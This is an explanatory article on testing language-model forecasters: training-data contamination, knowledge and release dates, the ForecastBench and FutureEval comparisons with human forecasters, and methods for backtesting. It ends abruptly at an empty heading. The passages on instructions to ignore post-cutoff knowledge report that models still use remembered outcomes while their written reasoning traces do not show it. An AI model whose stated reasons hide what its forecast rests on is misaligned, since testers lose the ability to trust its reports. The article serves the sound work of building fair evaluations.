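# Testing AI forecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known

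## The rule and the dates that decide whether a question is clean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to measure how good those estimates are and how they compare with the forecasts of skilled people. But models learn from text that reports events, so a model that has already learned an outcome can repeat it as a forecast. A fair test needs questions whose answers the model could not have seen in training or found by search. Checking whether a question qualifies mostly means comparing dates, some of which are less reliable than they look.

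### Questions and scores

A forecasting question is about how likely an event is, and it comes with a date and rules for settling the answer. Many of the questions in this research come from forecasting competition websites, such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, or from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a 2023 question on whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would achieve liftoff before 1 May. To count, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power. The question opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, but it resolved as Yes on 20 April. A question resolves when its answer is settled, which can happen well before the planned close.

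The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave Starship an 80% chance of launching scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it launched and 0.8² = 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. On the 914 test questions that Halawi and colleagues collected, the crowd forecast (the combined forecast of a site's users) scored 0.149. The best of their 14 language models, working without news articles, scored 0.208.

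A model that remembers the outcome can beat all of these scores. If its training text includes one article about the Starship launch, and the model retains that article, it can forecast 99% without any skill and score 0.0001. Researchers call this contamination. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that models scored about 0.11 on events from before their training data ended and about 0.26 on later ones. Harder questions do not seem to explain the gap. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models memorise more facts about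 the world, so the risk probably grows with model size and is greatest for the strongest forecasters.

### Two rules for a clean question

Most tests on past events rely on what could be called the cutoff rule, under which a question is clean if it resolves after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date the developer states as the end of the training data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with the question of whether a nuclear weapon would detonate in 2023. That question resolved on 1 January 2024, so it is a valid test for a model whose knowledge stops before the end of 2023, even if the tester asks it years later. The rule is convenient because the answers are already known and the tester can compute a score the same day.

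Karger and colleagues built their own test, ForecastBench, on a stricter rule. It admits only questions with "no known answer at the time of submission". This unknown-answer rule depends only on whether the answer is known when the forecast is made, regardless of what the model was trained on.

The two rules give different results once a model can search the web. Serious forecasting systems usually do search, because models without current news forecast badly. A knowledge cutoff limits only what a model learned in training, so a model with a 2022 cutoff and a browser can look up whether a nuclear weapon detonated in 2023. A tester who relies on the cutoff rule must therefore hide every page written after the supposed date of the forecast, and the filters for doing this let some pages through. These filters are unnecessary when nobody yet knows the answer, because no page contains it.

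"Unknown" is also a stricter condition than "unresolved", because a forecasting site may take hours or days to record an outcome. A forecast made in that interval may be based on news of the outcome. A tester who checks only whether the site still lists the question as open will accept some of these forecasts.

In a backtest, which uses events that have already resolved, the question's opening date also matters. If a question opened in November 2025 and resolved in March 2026, and the model's cutoff is January 2026, the outcome is later than the cutoff. But if the tester wants a forecast as of November, the model's training data includes two months of later news. Halawi and colleagues discarded every question that opened before their boundary date and resolved after it. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, excludes each pairing of model and question in which the question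 opened before the model's cutoff. The filter has to apply to pairings because a question that is clean for an older model can be contaminated for a newer one.

A later cutoff also gives a model a legitimate advantage, which neither rule removes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models with more recent background knowledge should predict better where recent trends matter, even without searching. This recency advantage can help one model outperform another on a clean question, even though neither knows the outcome.

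### One model and three questions

A developer might release a model in April 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2026, and a tester might query it in June 2026. These dates are realistic, since Anthropic's *Models overview* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *System Prompts* has an entry for that model dated 16 April 2026.

| Question resolves in | Cutoff rule | Unknown-answer rule | Verdict |
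|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | fails | fails | contaminated |
| March 2026 | passes | fails | doubtful |
| September 2026 | passes | passes | clean |

The December answer was published before the training data ended. The model may not have learned it, but the tester has no good way to tell, so should drop the question.

A question that resolved in March is hard to classify. Going by the stated January cutoff, the model has not seen the answer. But the developer may have kept working on the model until its release in April, and could have used material from after January. If the model can also search the web, the question is certainly not clean, because the answer is online by June.

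In June, no report of the September question's outcome existed in training data or anywhere else, so searching could not reveal it. The drawback is that the tester must wait three months for the score.

### Why a stated cutoff is a poor boundary

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) stresses that nobody meant these dates to separate training data from test data, and that they come with no guarantee. Companies also differ in what they report. Mistral, a French developer, did not report cutoffs when the paper was written. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single date, 30 April 2026.

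Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are August 2025 and January 2026. A tester who wants to exclude contamination needs the January date, but the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page lists August under "Knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the date up to which the company trained the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same help page gives the later of the two dates, so a tester who relied on it would have the right date for Haiku but one five months too early for Sonnet.

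Errors like this appear in research. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) puts the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 in early 2025, about a year before the date in Anthropic's documentation. The mistake is harmless there because the questions close on or after 1 September 2026, months after the model came out. It would have spoiled the test if the questions had been from the autumn of 2025.

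Even a correct cutoff date may cover only part of a model's training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training), then refine it on smaller collections of examples and human judgements (post-training). Karger and colleagues observe that stated cutoffs are usually based on the pre-training data and that post-training can add newer knowledge. Paleka and colleagues mention user preferences as one likely route, because companies collect them later and they can carry a little information about recent events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* chooses its models by cutoff date but describes this as "a selection criterion, not proof".

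It is unclear how much post-training adds to a model's knowledge of events after its cutoff. Halawi and colleagues tested models on 20 such events and found no leak. This is some evidence that the models of 2023 were clean, but a sample of 20 could miss leaks, and companies may train later models quite differently.

The best-known sign of a leak concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked its August 2024 version when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, and the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction saying its cutoff was November 2023 and repeated the question, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. News of the meeting had come out only on 8 November. The researchers doubt that this proves a leak, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October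 and the model could have guessed the most likely day. I also consider it weak evidence of a leak. The case is more useful for showing that asking a model where its knowledge ends is a weak check, since one added line changed whether this model gave the date.

News can also reach a model after training through the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported prompt that told Claude, whose training cutoff was then November 2024, that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. More recently, Willison (2026) quoted in August the prompt that Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 5. It states that the company suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, and that these events fall after the training cutoff. Anyone who asked Opus 5 in the Claude app to forecast whether access would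 return by August would have been testing whether it could find the answer in its prompt. Anthropic's updates to these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, the direct connection for programmers. A tester should therefore use the API and keep a copy of whatever prompt they use.

### The release date as the safe bound

Paleka and colleagues recommend using a model's release date, which is more reliable than its documented training cutoff. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, cannot contain information from after the day the developer released them.

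The argument holds only while the weights stay fixed. A tester can keep a copy of a model whose weights anyone can download, but depends on the provider to keep a model behind an API unchanged. Anthropic states that each of its model IDs refers to a pinned snapshot. Some of its older models also have short names that point to a dated version, so the record of the test should include the full ID. If providers began to update their models continuously, the bound would no longer hold.

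A possible compromise is a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, which Paleka and colleagues think might be enough in practice. The buffer must start from the right date to be useful. Three months after Sonnet 4.6's August 2025 cutoff is November, which is still inside the training data. The benefit of a buffer is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both cutoffs and 1 September 2026 for the release, so a three-month buffer would end at about the release date.

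In the worked example, the release date allows a question that resolves in May 2026, after the April release and before the June query. If the model has no search and the prompt contains no news, the answer cannot have reached the model, and the tester can score the forecast immediately. If the model can search, the question is no better than the one from March, because the release date protects only against contamination through training.

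### Fixed sets of past questions

Early studies used fixed collections of resolved questions. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, built a dataset called Autocast from 6,707 questions in three forecasting tournaments, and tested models on those that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. They supplied a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could read only what had appeared before the forecast. The best model got 65% of the true-or-false questions right, against 92% for the human crowd. Zou and colleagues warned that a model trained on data from after mid-2021 would not be forecasting faithfully on this set. *AutoCast++* (2023) used the same questions and left newer language models out of its comparisons to avoid this contamination, although they might well have done better.

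Halawi and colleagues collected a new set of questions that opened on or after 1 June 2023, after the cutoffs of the models they tested. This set went out of date just as quickly, because its questions had resolved by January 2024 and Karger and colleagues reported that the latest models had cutoffs later than that.

This expiry is the first of three drawbacks that Karger and colleagues find in fixed question sets. Researchers must collect new questions for each new generation of models, which makes it hard to track progress on one scale. Li and colleagues add that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest usable questions, and that comparing several models requires questions later than all of their cutoffs.

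Another drawback is that the cutoffs are imprecise, so even a new set has some doubtful questions like the one from March.

The last is commercial. Developers gain financially from a reputation for leading results, and they can tune a model towards a published set of questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues concede that some of this tuning is easy to spot, but subtler overfitting is harder to catch, and it can happen without any intent to cheat if the questions and answers turn up in the next round of training text. To avoid this, they replaced the fixed set with a continuing supply of questions about events that had not yet happened.

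## Running a live test and comparing models with people

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench as a live test. It records forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and holds a new round every two weeks. Models can still see what people have forecast. Ranking models against people also takes statistical work that has become controversial.

### A ForecastBench round

Each round draws on a bank of questions. Every day at midnight UTC, an automated system adds new questions, records outcomes, and removes questions that are invalid, low-quality or already resolved. The bank held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it. About a third were market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The system favours those with a lot of trading, which tend to be better. The others were dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates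 from regularly updated data on armed conflict, share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia pages. One template produces questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

Ten days before forecasts are due, the system draws the final set of questions from the bank. This gives the organisers time to survey human forecasters. For each market question, the system also stores that day's crowd forecast, called the freeze value. Developers receive the questions only on the due date. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), they should download the file at 0:00 UTC and upload their forecasts by 23:59:59. This leaves little time to game the test, and there are too many questions for a person to answer by hand in a day. FRI publishes each set of forecasts a day later, creating a public record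 of every model's predictions.

Forecasters give one probability that the event will happen for each market question, and up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, for dates between 7 days and 10 years after the due date. One round can therefore produce new scores for a decade, but the early results come mostly from forecasts for the nearest dates.

Models cannot improve their scores by skipping hard questions, because the organisers fill in missing forecasts. In the original design, a missing dataset forecast counted as 50% and a missing market forecast counted as the crowd forecast on the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some people might find the market rule too generous, but they wanted to avoid rewarding anyone for simply collecting prices from market websites.

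Scores change nightly as results come in. A market question can take years to resolve, so Karger and colleagues scored unresolved ones against the previous day's crowd forecast, then switched to the real outcome once it was known. The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score, so each type of question counts for half, regardless of how many questions it has.

### What has changed since the first rounds

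The first rounds gave models 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. Rounds now have 500, split equally between market and dataset questions.

The scoring has changed more. Plain Brier scores compare forecasters fairly only if everyone answers the same questions, and a model that joins in 2026 has missed every question from 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced a correction for difficulty in *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025). For a market question, they measure difficulty by the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, they use a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who never answered the same question.

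A new model now joins the main ranking, called the tournament leaderboard, after 50 days, because FRI found that estimating performance reliably takes about that long. A preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions. Early rankings can be short-lived. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still ahead in April.

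Since March 2026, the leaderboard has also used a new scale, the Brier Index (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). It equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so higher is better, perfect foresight scores 100% and always saying 50% scores 50%. Index values from different dates are not comparable. For example, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) traced the fall to a rise in the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, which the conversion to the index adds back.

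### The comparison with people in July 2024

The only human forecasts in ForecastBench so far come from its first round. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups worked on the same random sample of 200 questions from those given to the models. Each member of the public answered 20 of them in a one-hour survey. The superforecasters had nine days. They began with 20 questions each, and about halfway through they could start reading and discussing one another's forecasts. The researchers scored the median forecast of each group.

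| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the 17 models, with or without the freeze values. The superforecasters beat it (p < 0.001), and it roughly tied with the public, doing better on dataset questions and worse on market questions. The freeze values did not change its dataset score, so the whole improvement from 0.136 to 0.122 came from seeing the crowd forecast on market questions.

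### Copying the crowd forecast

A model can get a good score by copying a good crowd forecast. This is not leakage, because the crowd does not know the outcome either, but it does not show that the model has any forecasting skill. As of October 2025, the best model on market questions was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The prices were ten days old, and current prices would have been more accurate.

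Removing the market price from the prompt does not solve the problem if the model can search for it. Paleka and colleagues also pointed out that the original scoring treated the crowd forecast as the right answer while a market question was unresolved, so a model could get a near-perfect score by looking up that forecast. They recommend instead measuring how much more accurate a model is than the crowd.

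Suppose the market price is 0.70, a model forecasts 0.75, and the event happens. The model's Brier score is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the market's is 0.30² = 0.09, so the model has an edge of 0.0275. A forecaster that copies the market price also scores 0.09, so its edge is zero. If the event does not happen, the model scores 0.5625 and the market scores 0.49, so the model's edge is −0.0725.

If the true chance is 75%, as the model forecasts, its average gain is only 0.0025 per question. Gains and losses on single questions are so much larger that it would take more than a thousand independent questions of this kind to tell the model's skill from luck. Scoring against the crowd is worse, because it can rank the copier above the model even when the model is the better forecaster. If the price stays at 0.70 while the question is open, the model scores 0.0025 and the copier scores a perfect 0.

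Dominus measured this edge across ForecastBench, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions as of 11 August 2026, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, which is necessary because a few entries will beat the market by luck alone. Dominus has made the code public, so readers can check the result without knowing who the author is.

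Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer. On the 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843 (lower is better). A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore also score worse than the due-date price, and some of the 442 may have done that. Still, on the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

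FRI's own test runs are the clearest evidence of how much the market price matters, because FRI gave models the same questions with and without it. On market questions, the typical run scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments generally made the forecast worse.

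Two entries beat the market when Dominus tested them individually: a system from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which FRI had singled out because it was already doing well on much the same data.

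The superforecasters, like the models, could see the market price, and at least one wrote that it looked about right. Beating the market was therefore a fair test for both.

### Winning by betting on one outcome

A model can also top a live ranking through luck if a single event decides many of the questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model asked in September 2024, before the presidential election, to forecast American politics in 2025. Its honest forecasts would average over both possible winners, but it would have a better chance of ranking first if it picked one and answered every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

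Suppose 100 questions all depend on the same election, and each of the two candidates is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Two gamblers back different candidates, and each gives 90% to the outcomes that would follow if their candidate won. One of them will score 0.01 and the other 0.81. Each gambler's expected score is 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's, yet one of them is certain to come first. The more entries a leaderboard has, the more likely it is that some scored well through a lucky bet like this, even if no developer intended to gamble.

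Paleka and colleagues do not know whether current models behave like this, and they note that models' forecasts are often not consistent enough to amount to one big bet. They suggest testing over several separate periods, with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, so that each major event is still uncertain in only one period. ForecastBench's frequent rounds help only partly, because two rounds held two weeks apart before an election both depend on its result. Correlated questions also make statistical tests look more precise than they are. Dominus resampled questions as if they were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported intervals suggest.

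### The dispute over parity in 2026

In October 2025, superforecasters still led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that Cassi AI's system led the tournament leaderboard. A test for a difference in accuracy between that system and the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to establish a difference.

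Two forecasters can differ in skill even when a test gives a high p-value, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real gap. FRI wrote that its results fitted parity better than a lead for AI, but that they might change as more questions resolved. It also noted that the comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024 and on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human baseline is frozen at July 2024 while AI systems keep improving. The company adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals. This understates the discussion stage that Karger and colleagues describe, but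 an average of only eight superforecasters answered each question, and Good Judgment says that even its most basic commissions use 16 or more.

The age of the human baseline is a serious weakness. Current models and the 2024 superforecasters have no questions in common, so comparing them depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. On market questions, the human score also comes from only 57 resolved questions. Dominus checked whether those questions happened to suit the superforecasters by reweighting for how close each market price was to certainty, and their edge over the market hardly changed (from 0.0173 to 0.0179). This is reassuring about one possible bias, but it cannot show how well superforecasters would do today, particularly if they used AI themselves.

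Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. FRI gave special weight to Cassi's lead on market questions because these often call for judgement about novel events. But FRI's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which Good Judgment considers effectively dataset questions. Good Judgment's clients ask about emerging risks and unfamiliar political situations, where there is little data. I think this is a good reason not to extend the parity finding to those clients' questions, but it does not undermine the finding on ForecastBench's own questions.

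The company's last major complaint is that FRI's announcement did not mention that models could copy the market price from the prompt. This is a fair criticism, because most entries on the leaderboard do no better than that price. It applies less to Cassi's system, whose Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's. Copying the current price would only have matched the market's score, so the system must have added something or been lucky. It may well start from the crowd forecast, since an earlier Cassi entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj".

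New human forecasts would settle much of this. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote on 19 November that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. He had talked to people at FRI but still cited the July announcement.

### FutureEval and fresh human forecasts

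The forecasting site Metaculus runs a live test called FutureEval, which recruits people for each comparison so that it doesn't rely on an old baseline. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, with a team of AI systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 season, the two teams had 99 questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them, though a bot could still look for prediction market prices on similar questions.

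The bot team consists of the ten bots with the best total scores on the season's questions that the professionals do not answer. Choosing the team by scores on the shared questions would favour bots that were lucky on those questions. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

On a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). If the bots forecast 75% and the professionals 70%, the bots score 6.9 points. A negative average means the professionals were more accurate.

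| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the gap was about a quarter of one per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead, so the season gives no real evidence that they were better, though a small advantage could not have been detected. In spring, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, wide enough to include a modest lead for either side.

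These results weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments. In July, the company cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every season "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results later, on 2 September. FutureEval also meets two of the company's main demands, because its human forecasts are recent and its professionals can confer.

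The best individual human forecasters still have an advantage over bots. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in a combined ranking of individual people and bots, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Bots look stronger in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

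Rankings in an open tournament depend heavily on who else enters and how many questions they answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, placing it in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

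## Backtests when the model may remember the answers

Live tests are too slow for a developer who wants to know whether this week's change to a system helped. They are also hard to repeat, because the information available to a model changes between runs, as *WorldReasoner* points out. A backtest avoids the wait, and other researchers can rerun it on the same questions. Financial researchers have another reason to use old data. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* that a short period after a model's cutoff may not be enough to tell skill from chance, because markets are noisy and conditions change.

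The safest way to backtest a model is to drop every question it might have seen, but this can leave very few. *WorldReasoner* filtered 120 resolved questions by each model's cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the full set correctly, but only 52.7% of the questions left after filtering. These percentages imply that 55 questions were left and that GPT-5.4 answered about 83% of the other 65 correctly. Memory probably explains much of the difference, though the older questions may also have been easier. With 55 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 percentage points. GPT-4o, whose cutoff is almost two years earlier, kept 118 questions, so the two models' filtered scores are based on different sets of questions.

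Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the old questions and deal with the model's memory instead.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest method is to instruct the model to act as if its memory ended on a given date. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) sets the date and adds that, however familiar something feels, "you must assume you never learned it".

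Li and colleagues tested this kind of instruction on nine models, with about 470 questions from Metaculus tournaments. One group of 201 questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff of any of the models, so every model could have learned the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the outcomes had happened yet. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, a model should do equally well on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the groups. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn their outcomes thoroughly.

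Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. When Li and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the three reasoning models had an average gap of 0.097 in Brier score, compared with 0.067 for the other six models. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning traces did not refer to anything after the instructed date.

A reasoning trace with no sign that the model remembered the outcome is poor evidence that it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, and wrote in its trace that ceasefires within a year are historically rare. A careful forecaster in January 2023 could have written the same thing, so we can't tell from the trace whether the model remembered the outcome.

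Better prompt wording helps somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. They asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with the cutoff set no later than the year of the event, so the correct answer was always no. The success rate rose from 72% to almost 90%. On questions where later events mattered only indirectly, which are closer to forecasting, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51% to 66% with this method but fell to 25% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

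The clearest evidence against relying on instructions to answer as if from an earlier date comes from Qian and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated facts, such as American inflation in June 2023. Each option paired a value with a statement that the model already knew the outcome or was predicting it. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of answers marked as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy hardly changed.

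### Checking the dates of individual claims

Another approach is to audit the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each written rationale into single claims and search for the earliest date each claim was public. They weight the claims by Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast from adding a claim to different sets of the others. This gives the weighted share of the reasoning that rests on information from after the forecast date.

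The forecasting system TimeSPEC discards claims that fail a date check, looks for older evidence, and builds the final forecast only from claims that pass. In one test, the model Qwen3.5-35B ranked stocks by their predicted returns over the six months from December 2019, a period that included the start of the pandemic. With only a date instruction, it scored 0.704 on a scale where random rankings average 0.5. TimeSPEC reduced the score to 0.613 and the share of the reasoning that relied on leaked information from 26% to 12%, which suggests that much of the apparent skill was hindsight.

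The method can check only what the model writes down. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the leaked knowledge stays in the weights and could still influence the final forecast. Claude Sonnet 4 had a leaked share of 1.0% on 1,942 questions that had all resolved before its cutoff. It may have made little use of its memory, but given the clean traces that Li and colleagues found, it may also have used its memory without mentioning it in its stated reasons.

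### Why scores before and after the cutoff are not enough

A tester can compare a model's scores instead of relying on its explanations. If the model does much better on questions from before its cutoff, testers usually conclude that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models that should have passed. They scored each model only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, then compared its scores on the earlier and later halves of those questions.

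Four of the five models failed: GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their improvement in Brier score over the crowd forecast was 0.044 to 0.061 larger on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a model's background knowledge becoming less useful as time passes.

This reading depends on the stated cutoffs covering all of the training data. To support it, the researchers show that the gaps almost disappeared when they scored all five models on the same questions from March to July 2026. That is good evidence that the size of the gap depends on the length of the test period. It is weaker evidence that the stated cutoffs are accurate, because a model that had picked up outcomes from 2025 would also show no gap on these questions.

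The mathematical argument does not depend on these five models. On questions that resolve after its cutoff, a model cannot have memorised the outcomes, so its measured error is its honest error, the error it would make using only legitimate knowledge. On questions that resolved before the cutoff, its measured error is its honest error minus whatever it gained from leakage. The tester sees only the difference and cannot work out either number from that alone.

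Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it. Without leakage, its score on the earlier questions might still have been 0.14, and recency could explain the whole difference. It might instead have been 0.21, which would mean leakage lowered the score by 0.07. If the earlier questions were harder, it might have been 0.25, which would mean leakage lowered the score by 0.11. All three possibilities fit the data equally well. Adding questions would measure the 0.14 more precisely but would not show how much of it is due to skill, recency or leakage. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage.

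The proof deliberately allows the honest error to be as high as 1, which would mean complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. A tester could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that accuracy changes only slowly with recency, but would need a basis other than the scores for that assumption.

### What this means for the case against instructions

Li and colleagues also inferred leakage from a gap between earlier and later questions, so the objection applies to their result. They did check that the later questions were not harder. Metaculus users, forecasting in the first two weeks after each question opened, scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. This check addresses difficulty but not recency, because people can follow the news up to the day they forecast, while a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff.

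Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions from late 2024, and DeepSeek was ahead by 0.068. Because the questions were the same, difficulty cannot explain the lead. Li and colleagues argue that recency cannot explain it either, since both models forecast at the same distance from the outcome. But this comparison has the same weakness as before, because the models were at different distances from their training cutoffs. DeepSeek's training data ran at least three months later, which gave it fresher background knowledge as well as possible access to the answers. Its lead therefore cannot all be attributed to remembered outcomes.

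This problem weakens the estimate of leakage more than the case against relying on instructions. The models were told to use nothing from after January 2023, so if DeepSeek did better because it knew the news of autumn 2024, it was still using knowledge the instruction ruled out. The results of Qian and colleagues also avoid the problem, because they compare answers to the same questions with and without the instruction.

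The 52% of the gap that remained is harder to interpret, because some of it may have nothing to do with leakage. An event later in 2023 is much closer to January 2023 than one in 2025 is, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would probably forecast it better.

The best evidence in Li and colleagues that the models remembered outcomes is the timing of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 around its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's worsened by about 0.17 around its own cutoff a few months later. An effect of recency should be gradual, so a sudden change at each model's own cutoff points to memory. But the scores are quarterly averages, so it is hard to distinguish a sudden change from a fast but gradual one.

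### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

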